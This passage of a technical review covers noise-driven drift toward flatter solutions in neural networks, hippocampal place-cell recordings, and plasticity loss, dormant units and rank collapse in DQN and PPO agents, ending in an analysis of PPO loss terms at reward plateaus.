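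The phases have no sharp boundaries because all three processes run at the same time, at different speeds. Each phase is the period in which one process dominates. To tell directed from undirected drift, researchers need a statistic that could show a trend, such as the maze agent's route score. The steady rise in that score looks more like directed drift, while the noise-driven movement of place fields in Kumar and colleagues' model looks more like undirected drift.

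### Why noise favours flat solutions

Ratzon and colleagues explain the directed phase with a loss that depends on only two weights:

L(x, y) = (xy)².

The loss is zero wherever y = 0, so the x-axis is the level floor of a valley whose walls are steeper where x is larger. Changing y from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.09 at x = 3, but only to 0.01 at x = 1.

On the floor itself the gradient is zero, so without noise the weights stay where they are. Suppose noise moves them from (3, 0) to (3, 0.1). The next step of gradient descent changes them by

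−η(2xy², 2x²y) = −η(0.06, 1.8),

where η is the learning rate. Most of this step returns y towards the floor, but a small part of it lowers x. If the noise had moved y to −0.1 instead, the change in y would have the opposite sign, but x would still fall, because the change in x depends on y². Noise that moves y up and down equally often therefore still moves x towards the flatter part of the valley on average. The noise also moves x at random, so the weights wander along the floor with a bias.

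The kind of noise determines how the bias changes along the valley. If update noise has standard deviation s, the average of y² settles near s²/(4ηx²), because steep walls keep y close to the floor. Multiplying by 2ηx gives an average pull on x of s²/(2x) per step, which gets stronger as the valley gets flatter. Label noise is random error in the target output, with standard deviation σ. A larger x amplifies both the effect of this noise and the force that corrects it, so y² averages about ησ² everywhere along the valley. The pull is then 2η²σ²x, which fades as x approaches zero.

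In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind for networks of any depth trained with label noise. Among solutions with no training error, the stable ones are those where the output is less sensitive to small changes in the weights than at neighbouring solutions. In one experiment, a network learned to draw a curve through a set of points. With label noise, it first fitted the points and then, over a much longer time, simplified the curve to a length of about 4.3. Without the noise, training stopped at a curve about 5.2 long. The solutions found without noise also depended much more on the starting weights.

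When the learning rate η is small, reaching the valley floor takes on the order of 1/η steps. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, analysed the later movement along the floor over about 1/η² steps. With a learning rate of 0.001, these are roughly 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time needed to learn the task and quadruples the time needed for the later change.

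In the corridor network, flatter solutions have more silent units. If a unit's input is well below zero in every situation, small changes to its weights don't affect the output. Each silent unit therefore adds several directions in which the loss is completely flat. Ratzon and colleagues confirmed that the share of active units closely followed the number of directions in which the loss still curved.

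In a network with many weights, theory predicts that update noise reduces the sum of the logarithms of these curvatures, while label noise reduces their plain sum. Halving a curvature of 0.01 lowers the sum of logarithms as much as halving a curvature of 10, but it lowers the plain sum by only 0.005, compared with 5 for the larger curvature. Update noise can therefore flatten gently curved directions completely, which silences units, whereas label noise mostly reduces the largest curvatures.

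### Varying the task, the learning rule and the noise

A result from one small network might depend on its design, so Ratzon and colleagues ran 1,151 simulations with varied settings. Some networks learned a simplified prediction task, while others learned to match random inputs to random outputs or to smoothed versions of those outputs. All but a few simulations showed fast learning followed by much slower directed change at low loss.

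In 178 of the simulations, only the amount of noise differed. The time the layer took to become sparse varied by orders of magnitude with the noise, but the networks that finished all ended up about equally sparse. With plain gradient descent and no noise, nothing changed after the initial convergence. This control is the best evidence that noise causes the late change, because the network still had the same spare weights and solutions available.

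Some learning rules made the layer sparse without added noise. One of them, stochastic error descent, has noise built in, because it tries a random change to the weights, measures the effect on the loss, and moves along or against that change. Two others, Adam and RMSprop, are widely used methods that adjust the step size for each weight according to its recent gradients. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that this adjustment acts as noise near a solution. Both methods divide by a running average of gradient size. When gradients are tiny, this average is tiny too, so the steps can still be sizeable.

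*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) showed mathematically that Adam moves towards flatter solutions when its gradients are noisy. With label noise, it reduces the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along the individual weights. Small curvatures count for more in this sum than in a sum of the curvatures themselves, which helped Adam find sparser solutions than ordinary gradient descent in a regression problem. The theory relies on noisy gradients, so it doesn't directly explain the simulations in which Adam had no added noise.

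Label noise led to a different kind of sparsity, as the theory predicts. Fewer units fell silent, but the units became active for fewer inputs. Suppose each of ten units responds to eight of ten inputs at first, and later to only two. The share of active unit-input pairs drops from 80% to 20%, but the share of active units stays at 100%, so counting silent units would miss the change.

Ratzon and colleagues also reran a published model by Qin and colleagues that uses a more biologically plausible learning rule, which strengthens or weakens connections according to the activity of the units they join. This model too learned the task, then became sparser, then drifted while the share of active units stayed constant. Qin and colleagues had concentrated on the last stage, so they described drift without a trend.

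The kind of drift depends on the learning rule and the noise, so Ratzon and colleagues propose inferring the rule from the drift it produces. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) takes up this idea by comparing image classifiers and recurrent networks trained with different rules for learning a series of tasks.

### Recordings from the hippocampus

Ratzon and colleagues looked for a similar phase in brain recordings from CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells. The mouse recordings came from Khatib, Jercog, Sheintuch and their colleagues, and the rat recordings came from Karlsson and colleagues. The table shows the slopes of straight lines fitted to the data, with each measure scaled to 1 in the first session.

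| Dataset | Animals | Earlier exposure | Period | Slope for number or share of cells | Slope for spatial information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khatib | 8 mice | 3–5 days | 200 minutes | −0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Jercog | 12 mice | None | 10 days | −0.052 | 0.094 |
| Karlsson | 9 rats | None | Up to 11 days | −0.048 | 0.054 |
| Sheintuch | 8 mice | None | 8 days | −0.026 | 0.068 |

All eight slopes differed significantly from zero. The slopes for Khatib and colleagues' data are small because time is measured in minutes. Over 200 minutes, they would amount to a 6% fall in the share of place cells and a 40% rise in spatial information.

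The direction of change matches the corridor network in every dataset, but the recordings are weaker evidence than the simulations. Three of the experiments began in an unfamiliar environment, so some of the change could be part of learning, and no loss curve shows when learning ended. Jercog and colleagues' data also give only the number of active cells, not the fraction, and they recorded with electrodes, which can lose contact with cells over several days. Khatib and colleagues' results are the most relevant to late change because their mice already knew the track.

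A reviewer of the study objected that drift in familiar environments appears stationary, with individual cells changing but no overall trend. Ratzon and colleagues replied that most such experiments begin after long exposure, when the directed phase is already over. They pointed to recordings by Geva and colleagues from mice that had already spent six to nine days in the environment. Neither the share of place cells nor their spatial information showed a trend. This fits the proposed phases, but the five experiments differ in their arenas, species and recording methods. Following the same animals from their first visit until the trend stops would be a better test.

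### Sparse solutions may simply be more common

The slow trend could also have a cause other than flatness. *Stability through plasticity* (Natrajan and Fitzgerald, 2025) models drift as random movement among weight settings that all produce exactly the same output. Its main network has 15 inputs, 12 hidden units and one output, and must give the right output in eight situations. A unit's activity is 0 if its input is below 0, equal to its input between 0 and 5, and fixed at 5 above that.

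Units with inputs between 0 and 5 are "engaged", because a small change in input changes their activity. Outside that range, the input can vary widely without affecting activity. If a unit's input can lie anywhere from −50 to 50, the engaged range covers only 5% of the possibilities. More solutions therefore have few engaged units than have many, so random movement among solutions will usually lead to states with few engaged units. In the simulations, the share of engaged units fell at first and then stayed low, while the units that were engaged kept changing. Random changes to the weights also caused smaller errors after drift than before it.

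This sequence looks just like directed drift followed by undirected drift, but the movement has no bias towards robust solutions. The result depends on how large the weights can become. If inputs could range only from −5 to 5, the engaged range would cover half the possible values, and sparse solutions would have a smaller advantage. Natrajan and Fitzgerald found that drift increased robustness more when they allowed larger weights. Large weights also made it harder to learn anything new, because units that are not engaged provide no gradient.

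Researchers could test this explanation by measuring the inputs to silent units. Natrajan and Fitzgerald predict that these inputs start close to the threshold after learning and then spread far below it. Recordings of neurons' internal voltages could reveal this spread, and in an artificial network researchers can read the inputs directly.

Their work also makes random change a more plausible explanation for the steady growth of the maze agent's route code. It seemed a poor explanation because random changes should weaken a code as often as they strengthen it, but that holds only if strong and weak codes are equally common among the available solutions. If most near-optimal networks separate the routes strongly and training first reaches one that doesn't, random changes could strengthen the code until it reaches a typical level. Nobody has measured what share of near-optimal networks separate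 the routes strongly.

### Keeping the output correct as the code changes

When the hidden layer drifts, the layers that take input from it usually have to change too. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) demonstrated this in *Not all solutions are created equal* by moving the weights of two-layer linear networks at random among solutions with identical outputs. They trained a linear decoder on the hidden layer at the start and then kept it fixed. The decoder's performance deteriorated rapidly, but the network still gave the right answers because its output weights had changed along with the hidden layer.

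The same thing can happen to a probe trained at an early checkpoint and applied to a later one. Its score may fall only because the information has moved to other units. McGrath and colleagues, in their chess study, and Bush and colleagues, in Sokoban, avoided this by training new probes for every checkpoint.

Adjusting the output weights requires continued learning. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, trained a network with small amounts of noise until its error was low. In one version, training continued and the error stayed low while the hidden layer drifted. In another, they froze the output weights and let the hidden weights drift at random with no learning signal, and performance deteriorated markedly. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from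 freezing the output weights.

A fixed readout can keep working while the hidden layer changes. Natrajan and Fitzgerald kept the output weights constant and allowed the hidden layer to change only in ways that cancelled out at the output. For example, if two units have the same output weight, and one's activity rises by 1 while the other's falls by 1, the output stays the same. Random drift doesn't stay within such limits by itself, so something has to correct the errors or restrict the changes.

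Noise may also restrict which codes a network keeps. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights all represent the inputs with the same pattern of similarities, which the task determines. Individual units can still change their responses, as long as that pattern stays the same. Robustness to noise in the inputs doesn't impose this restriction.

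### What would have to hold in reinforcement learning

Ratzon and colleagues name three requirements for directed drift: more weights than the task needs, noise, and a learning rule that at least roughly follows the gradient. Deep reinforcement learning agents typically meet all three. But the mathematical results also assume a fixed loss function with a connected set of equally good solutions, which is harder to guarantee when the agent's policy determines its training data.

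An agent at the junction with two ten-step paths can switch from the left path to the right without affecting its return. It will then train on views from the right-hand path, and weights that predicted values well on the left may predict them badly there. The switch therefore changes which weights give a low loss. Views that don't matter to the task could also affect how fast the network changes. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) found that the rate of drift in several kinds of network depends on all the inputs, including those irrelevant to the task.

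The loss may also still be falling after the return levels off, because the critic is improving its predictions or the policy is growing more certain, as the gridworld agent's probably was. A policy would need infinitely large weights to be completely certain, whereas the theory assumes that the best solutions have finite weights.

The noise must also be strong enough. In Kumar and colleagues' place-field agent, chance variation in experience was not enough to make the fields drift.

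For the maze agent, flatter solutions would also have to separate the routes more. This is plausible, since a wide gap between the two activity patterns might protect the choice of route from small changes in the weights. But this doesn't follow from the corridor results, which come from a network without recurrent connections. Ratzon and colleagues expect other architectures and kinds of noise to produce different changes in activity.

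Halving the learning rate could test the explanation in the maze. If gradient noise moves the network along a valley of equally good solutions, the late growth of the route code should take about four times as many steps. If the growth comes from ordinary learning that is still reducing a loss, it should take only about twice as many.

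## Atari agents whose features deteriorate with continued training

The corridor network maintained its performance even as its units changed and some became inactive. In agents that play Atari games, units also become inactive and layers become simpler as training continues, but these changes often come with slower learning and sometimes with a collapse in the return. One difference is that the corridor network predicted views that obeyed the same rules throughout training, whereas an agent that learns values learns from targets that depend partly on its own estimates.

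### Targets that move with the predictions

A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts the return Q(s, a) of each possible action a in a situation s, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It stores its recent experience, typically the last million steps, and trains on small random batches of it. For a step that led from s to s′ with reward r, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q̄(s′, a′),

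where Q̄ is an older copy of the same network. Researchers call this use of predictions as targets bootstrapping. The copy keeps the targets constant for a while, but the agent regularly replaces it with a newer one, in one standard setup every 8,000 steps.

The target for a step changes whenever the highest prediction at the next state, s′, changes. Suppose a step earns no reward, γ is 0.99 and the highest prediction at s′ is 10, so the target is 9.9. If training later raises that prediction to 12, the target becomes 11.88, although nothing in the game has changed. The training data also change as the policy changes. Both kinds of change can continue after the return levels off. In Pong, the agent's preferred actions kept changing even late in training.

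### Effective rank and dormant units

Most of the research concerns a network's features, meaning the activity of its last hidden layer, from which it computes its outputs as weighted sums. Researchers arrange this activity in a matrix with a row for each situation and a column for each of the d units. The singular values of the matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how strongly the activity extends along a set of perpendicular directions. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the effective rank as the smallest k for which

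(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99.

(This is a different Kumar from the one who led the place-field study.)

A dormant unit is one that is hardly active in any situation. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give unit i the score

sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ| over situations) / (the same average, taken over all units in the layer),

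where hᵢ is the unit's activity. The scores in a layer average 1, and a unit counts as dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold, such as 0 or 0.1. Here are both measures for an invented layer of three units at two checkpoints:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in situation 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Activity in situation 2 | 0, 2, 0 | 4, 4, 0 |
| Activity in situation 3 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
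| Singular values | 2, 2, 2 | 6.5, 0, 0 |
| Effective rank | 3 | 1 |
| Dormancy scores | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 |

Only the third unit has become dormant, but the effective rank has fallen to 1 because the other two units now always have the same activity.

### Falling rank near the peak of performance

Kumar and colleagues first trained DQNs offline, on a fixed collection of another agent's games. After an initial learning period, the effective rank of the features fell, eventually to between 20 and 100 in a layer of 512 units. The rank generally began to fall around when the return peaked, and the two then declined together. This happened even with four times as much data.

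In agents that collected their own data, the rank fell earlier when the network was updated more times per game step. In Seaquest, the network's prediction errors grew as the rank fell, and the return then levelled off. In that case, the features worsened before the plateau and may have helped cause it.

Several control experiments suggested that bootstrapping caused the fall in rank. The rank still fell when the network only evaluated a fixed policy, and in a small gridworld it fell even with a new network for each round of fitting. It did not fall when the targets were the actual returns recorded in the games.

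Kumar and colleagues explain this with a theory of simplified networks. Gradient descent fits the strong directions in the targets faster than the weak ones, so each network loses a little of the weak directions. If every network reproduces a weak direction at 90% of its strength and the next network copies the result, about 12% of the original strength is left after 20 rounds. Actual returns would supply the direction at full strength every time. With bootstrapping, the rewards can restore some of the lost detail, but they add less as the predictions approach their final values. The theory therefore predicts that rank will fall when value learning has nearly settled, which fits the timing in the offline games.

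A penalty that kept the largest and smallest singular values closer together improved offline DQNs in all 16 games tested, by a median of 74.5%. Among agents that collected their own data, it improved Rainbow, an extended version of DQN, by a median of 20.6% but made plain DQN 11.5% worse. Kumar and colleagues concede that the penalty treats a symptom of the problem rather than its cause.

### Testing whether a checkpoint can still learn

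Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, directly measured how well agents' networks could still learn. They trained DQN, Rainbow and a third value-learning agent on five Atari games and saved a checkpoint every million frames for 50 million frames. They then trained a copy of each checkpoint to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, and measured the remaining error after a fixed number of updates. In most games, later checkpoints had modestly higher error on average. Lyle and colleagues called this capacity loss, but the usual name is now plasticity loss. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines plasticity as a network's ability to adapt quickly to new targets.

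Lyle and colleagues also followed Rainbow agents for 200 million frames in 57 games. Their version of the rank counts the singular values above a fixed threshold, so it drops to zero if all activity fades. In most games, this rank declined after the first checkpoint, at 10 million frames. The decline therefore began early in training, but the researchers do not compare its timing with when each game's return levelled off.

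In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the features of some agents collapsed almost completely. An agent that never finds a reward has targets close to zero everywhere, and it can fit them by shrinking its activations to zero. The double DQN agent earned no reward at any point in training. Lyle and colleagues then added outputs to the network and trained them to stay close to scaled-up versions of their initial values. With this change, double DQN overtook a standard Rainbow agent in the last 40 million frames, so poor features had probably helped keep its return at zero. The same method slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids.

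### Units that fall silent and stay silent

Sokar and colleagues found that the share of dormant units in DQNs rose steadily throughout training, in runs of 10 or 40 million frames. The rise therefore began before the return leveled off.

To find out why units go dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier, first with fixed labels and then with labels reshuffled every 20 epochs. The number of dormant units fell with fixed labels but rose with changing ones, jumping at each reshuffle. Dormant units also accumulated in agents trained offline on fixed data, but not when the targets were fixed as well. They conclude that moving targets, rather than changing data, are the main cause.

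A falling rank may have a different cause from dormant units. In Kumar and colleagues' gridworld, the rank stayed high when the targets were the true values of a changing policy, so changing targets alone did not reduce it. The shuffled labels produced dormant units without any bootstrapping. A high rank and many dormant units can also occur together in one agent. After 10 million frames of the game DemonAttack, a DQN trained with frequent updates, which usually produce many dormant units, still had an effective rank of 449.

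Once a unit had become dormant, it usually stayed that way. Removing dormant units during training did not affect the return, so the policy did not need them, but they may still have mattered for learning. Sokar and colleagues took a network that had many dormant units after 40 million frames of training and tried to teach it the predictions of a successful agent. Its performance got worse, while a new network given the same task kept improving.

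The old and new networks differed in more than their dormant units, so this comparison does not show that dormancy was the cause. Experiments with a method called ReDo provide better evidence. ReDo regularly gives dormant units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged if the units were completely inactive. Across 17 games, ReDo prevented the drop in performance that otherwise occurred when DQNs made more updates per step. Resetting random units or the most active ones instead made performance collapse. ReDo did not improve performance in simulated robot tasks, where the networks were probably larger than necessary.

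### No single measure explains the loss

If low rank or dormant units caused plasticity loss in general, they should accompany it in every task. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, checked this with 128 DQN agents on small problems, in which the agent sees an image and chooses one of ten actions. They paused training every 5,000 steps and trained copies of the network on ten random targets for 2,000 steps each. They defined plasticity as

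P = b − (average loss at the end of this training),

where b is a fixed baseline, such as the variance of the targets. If b is 1 and the remaining loss rises from 0.1 at the start to 0.4 at a later checkpoint, plasticity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6.

Feature rank, the number of inactive units and the size of the weights were each associated with higher plasticity in some problems and lower plasticity in others, so Lyle and colleagues conclude that none of them is the general cause. Copies from later checkpoints reduced their error more slowly and erratically, but did not get stuck at a high error. This suggests that the loss function had become more sharply curved around the trained weights and so harder to descend. Because the study tracks plasticity against training steps and not against return, it cannot show whether plasticity fell before or after return levelled off.

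One cause is the optimizer Adam, which divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. By default, the first average keeps 90% of its old value at each step, while the second keeps 99.9% and so adapts more slowly. If the targets suddenly change and the gradients jump from almost nothing to a constant size, the updates ten steps later are about 6.5 times their normal size. In one experiment with reshuffled labels, such updates left most of a network's units inactive. Making the second average adapt faster and keeping the divisor from getting too small solved the problem.

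The most effective remedies made the loss smoother. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity for each input, improved double DQN across the 57 Atari games, though Lyle and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement came from better plasticity.

### Collapse in PPO agents

The maze agent learned with PPO rather than DQN. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) showed that PPO agents can deteriorate too. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks, usually with separate actor and critic networks. The actor's rank declined in five of the six games, and the return collapsed in three. Their rank measure squares the singular values, so it gives less weight to weak directions than Kumar and colleagues' measure does. For singular values of 20, 1 and 0.1, their measure gives a rank of 1, while Kumar and colleagues' gives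 2.

The deterioration started well before the return fell. The inputs to the units in the actor's last hidden layer grew throughout training, and the rank of the layer's features eventually dropped, finally collapsing at the same time as the return. By then, nearly all the units in that layer were inactive, so the agent chose among its actions with the same nearly equal probabilities in every game state. In Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high at this point, so a failing critic can't explain the collapse.

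PPO is supposed to prevent sudden changes by limiting how far each update phase can move an action's probability in a given situation. This limit works badly if different situations have nearly the same features. Suppose only one unit is still active, with an activity of 1 in situation x and 2 in situation y, and both available actions start with a probability of 0.5. Updates in x that raise the first action's probability to 0.60 also raise it to 0.69 in y. If the limit is a 20% change, the probability in x has just reached it, but the probability in y has already changed by 38%.

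Moalla and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising changes in the inputs to the actor's units from one policy to the next. This raised the rank and prevented the collapse in Phoenix and NameThisGame. Sharing layers between the actor and critic also helped in these two games, but it worsened the problem in Gravitar, where rewards are rare, and in a version of Phoenix with 90% of the rewards hidden.

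The maze agent's late change does not look like this kind of collapse, even though the agent has both shared layers and a rare reward. Its return held up for six million steps, and its activity separated the routes more and more clearly. However, its maze was much simpler than an Atari game, and Moalla and colleagues did not test recurrent networks.

### When a low rank does no harm

An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, so a DQN makes at most 18 predictions in each situation. These predictions depend on no more than 18 directions in the activity of its last hidden layer, however many units the layer has. The 20 to 100 directions left in Kumar and colleagues' agents could therefore have been enough for all the predictions they were making at the time.

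At the late checkpoint in the table, any weighted sum of the units gives the three situations values in the ratio 2:4:1. The output weights can fit true values of 2, 4 and 1 exactly, but if the true values change to 2, 1 and 4, no output weights can fit them, and the earlier layers have to change. At the early checkpoint, changing the output weights is enough to fit any three values.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found no general link between rank and performance in a large study, *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. In Atari games, the two were positively correlated when they varied only the learning rate of one algorithm, but the correlation disappeared, and almost reversed, when they included more kinds of network and a wider range of settings. Rank fell to a very low value early in training, while agents were learning simple behaviours, and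 the agents learned to earn high returns afterwards. In some runs, a third phase followed in which the network could no longer represent what was needed.

Two tests can help distinguish useful compression from a lost ability to learn. Removing dormant units or weak directions shows whether the current policy depends on them. Training a copy of the checkpoint and a newly initialised network on the same new targets, for the same number of updates, shows whether the checkpoint can still learn. If it does as well as the new network, its low rank has done little to reduce its ability to learn.

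The choice of prediction targets matters because a network that learns random targets slowly might still adapt well to changes in its own game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) describes a more realistic sequence of targets. Its agent played the game Up n Down for 200 million frames, and each policy saved along the way, one every 10 million frames, defined a value-prediction problem. For the maze agent, one could move the hidden target in the maze and compare how quickly the checkpoints from two and six million steps adapt. If the later checkpoint adapted more slowly, the network would have been losing plasticity while its route code grew.

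### Which causes and remedies have held up

Later work gives more reasons not to rely on counts of dormant units. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the count depends on the chosen inputs and threshold. In an image-classification experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the number of dead units fell as the number of classes grew from 5 to 100, partly because a larger set of test images was more likely to activate any given unit. In *PRIME* (2026), where PPO agents learned to control drones, two methods had nearly the same share of dormant units but performed differently. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) found that ReDo failed to restore learning in a newer type of network with layer normalization and connections that skip layers. The paper proposes looking for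 units with weak gradients instead, since a unit can be active without learning.

Moving targets remain a well-supported cause of plasticity loss, but how they cause it is still in dispute. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) found that shrinking updates, dormant units and falling rank each failed to explain the loss in at least one setting it tested. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for several independent mechanisms, so fixing one may leave the others in place. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two mechanisms, a loss of rank and a weakening of gradients. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found that how random the policy is also matters for PPO agents with continuous actions, but they still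 describe the causal mechanisms as not clearly identified.

According to *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026), loss of plasticity is less of a problem when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly. Experiments with reshuffled labels may therefore exaggerate the problem for an agent whose predictions shift a little at a time.

Resets and normalization still help in many settings, but combining them doesn't always help more. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise. Methods that preserve plasticity made learning more robust on the two harder tasks, but resets combined with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Another approach is to remove many of the network's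 connections. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large, fully connected networks developed more dormant units and much weaker gradients late in training, while large sparse networks kept learning without resets.

Bordne and Biedenkapp also found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training, and that unstable value learning was the main cause of failure in the hardest noisy tasks. If plasticity loss is also greatest early in other settings, it is unlikely to explain changes that begin only after the return has levelled off.

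## What can keep the weights moving when reward is flat

PPO, the algorithm that trained the maze agent, sums several objectives, all of which update the shared recurrent layer. Each can keep changing that layer after the return levels off. One reason appears even in a task with a single choice between two actions.

### A policy gradient that shrinks but never vanishes

If an agent earns 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one, its expected return is p, the probability that it picks the right one. This probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the right action's logit minus the wrong one's, and the gradient of the return with respect to z is p(1 − p). The gradient shrinks as the agent becomes more certain, but it stays positive because p can't reach 0 or 1 at any finite z. A convergence proof in *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation*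 (2025) uses the same fact, that a softmax policy, the standard way to turn logits into probabilities, gives every action a positive probability after any finite number of updates.

If learning follows this gradient exactly, z grows at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) = 1/(2 + 2 cosh z),

where t is training time, the number of updates multiplied by the learning rate. Turning the fraction over and integrating from z = 0, where both actions are equally likely, gives

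t = 2z + 2 sinh z.

The agent reaches p = 0.99 at z = 4.60, after about 108 units of time, and p = 0.999 at z = 6.91, after 1,013 units. The second stretch takes up 89% of the training time and would look like a long plateau on a learning curve, because the return rises by only 0.009. Over the same stretch, the logit gap grows by 50%.

*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives the rule for any number of actions: each action's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. With a separate logit for each of two actions, one rises while the other falls, so the gap between them grows twice as fast and all the times above halve. The shortfall from the best return still eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

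An agent takes longer to learn choices that have little effect on reward. If the right action is worth only Δ more than the wrong one, the gradient is Δp(1 − p), and reaching any given p takes 1/Δ times as long. In the maze, a needless turn reduces the reward by a little under 0.01. With Δ = 0.01, the agent needs 1,328 units to reach p = 0.9, which is longer than it needs to reach 0.999 when the whole reward depends on the choice. An agent can therefore still be learning to avoid needless turns on the way after it has settled whether to take the shortcut.

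A growing logit gap can also change the hidden layer. In the two-weight toy network, where z = w₁ × w₂ and w₁ is the hidden unit's activity, gradient ascent changes both weights. If the weights start equal, they stay equal, so raising z from 4.60 to 6.91 raises the unit's activity by 23%, from 2.14 to 2.63. Such growth would raise the maze agent's route score only if the difference between the routes grew faster than the largest distance in the layer.

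Reward can also level off while the policy is still far from the best one, so a flat return is weak evidence that the policy has nothing left to learn. Mei and Osband simulated a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, starting from probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Standard policy gradient moved towards a suboptimal action and took more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. The best action's logit always rises, but at a rate proportional to its small probability. The worst action keeps the average reward low, so the second-best action is above average and its logit rises faster. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) describes the result as extremely flat regions in the optimisation landscape.

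### The terms of the PPO loss

PPO minimises

L = −E[min(ρₜÂₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Âₜ)] + c_V E[(V(oₜ, hₜ) − V̂ₜ)²] − c_H E[H(π(· | oₜ, hₜ))].

The first term improves the policy, the second trains the critic, and the third is a bonus for randomness. E is the average over a batch of recent experience. Garcin and colleagues, who trained PPO agents on Procgen, used ε = 0.2, c_V = 0.5 and c_H = 0.01. Liu and Borisyuk do not state their settings.

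In the policy term, ρₜ is the current probability of the action taken, divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. The advantage Âₜ estimates how much better the action turned out than the critic expected. It is a weighted sum of TD errors,

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 1, the advantage estimate equals the actual return minus the critic's prediction. A smaller λ gives more weight to the critic's later predictions, which reduces noise but lets the critic's errors bias the policy update.

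PPO's clip limits the change in an action's probability to a factor of 1 ± ε per round of updates, but this barely restrains an agent that is becoming more certain. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.99 never reaches the upper limit of 1.2, because its probability can rise only to 1, a ratio of 1.01. The wrong action's probability can still fall to 0.8 times its old value each round, which allows a tenfold reduction in 11 rounds.

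In the critic term, V̂ₜ is the advantage plus the critic's earlier prediction. This term can keep changing the network as long as the predictions are inaccurate or the targets keep moving, as they do for the Atari agents. Even a critic that predicts the average return perfectly has some error in each episode, because an agent that samples its actions gets different returns from the same situation. These errors cancel on average but not within a batch. *EasyPPO* (2026) found that prompts with more variable returns contributed larger critic gradients in a nine-billion-parameter language model.

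A route code can also improve the critic's predictions. In the earlier example, the discounted reward was 0.74 by the shortcut and 0.61 by the long path. An agent trained at p = 0.8 that takes every open shortcut uses the long path in 20% of episodes. If its critic couldn't distinguish the routes, the best single prediction would be 0.714, and the average squared error would be at least 0.0027. A layer that separates the routes removes that error without changing what the agent does.

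H in the last term is the entropy of the action probabilities, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. For two actions, the bonus adds −c_H z p(1 − p) to the gradient, so the policy and entropy terms together give

p(1 − p)(Δ − c_H z).

This is zero at z = Δ/c_H. With c_H = 0.01 and the whole reward depending on the choice (Δ = 1), the balance point is z = 100, which no agent will reach in practice. With Δ = 0.01, it is z = 1, where the agent still picks the wrong action 27% of the time. When two paths are equally good, Δ is zero, and the bonus steadily moves the probabilities back towards one half without affecting the return. The bonus can therefore produce change at a plateau, but it can also prevent change by stopping the policy from becoming more certain.

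All of these terms can be active at a plateau. A term's effect on the route code depends on whether it pushes the shared layer steadily in one direction or only in random ones, and on how large the resulting steps are.

### Rescaled advantages and Adam's step sizes

Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the official code subtracts the mean advantage of each small batch and divides by the standard deviation. The article lists several libraries that follow this code closely, including one that Liu and Borisyuk adapted for their water maze agents and cited again for the shortcut maze. Their agents may have used rescaled advantages, but they don't confirm this in their papers.

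In the two-action example, a perfect critic predicts p, so the advantage is 1 − p for the right action and −p for the wrong one. The standard deviation of the advantages is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the advantages by it changes the gradient from p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)), which is ten times as large at p = 0.99 and 32 times as large at p = 0.999. The training time becomes t = 4 sinh(z/2).

| p (also the return) | Logit gap z | Training time, raw advantages | Training time, rescaled advantages |
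|---|---|---|---|
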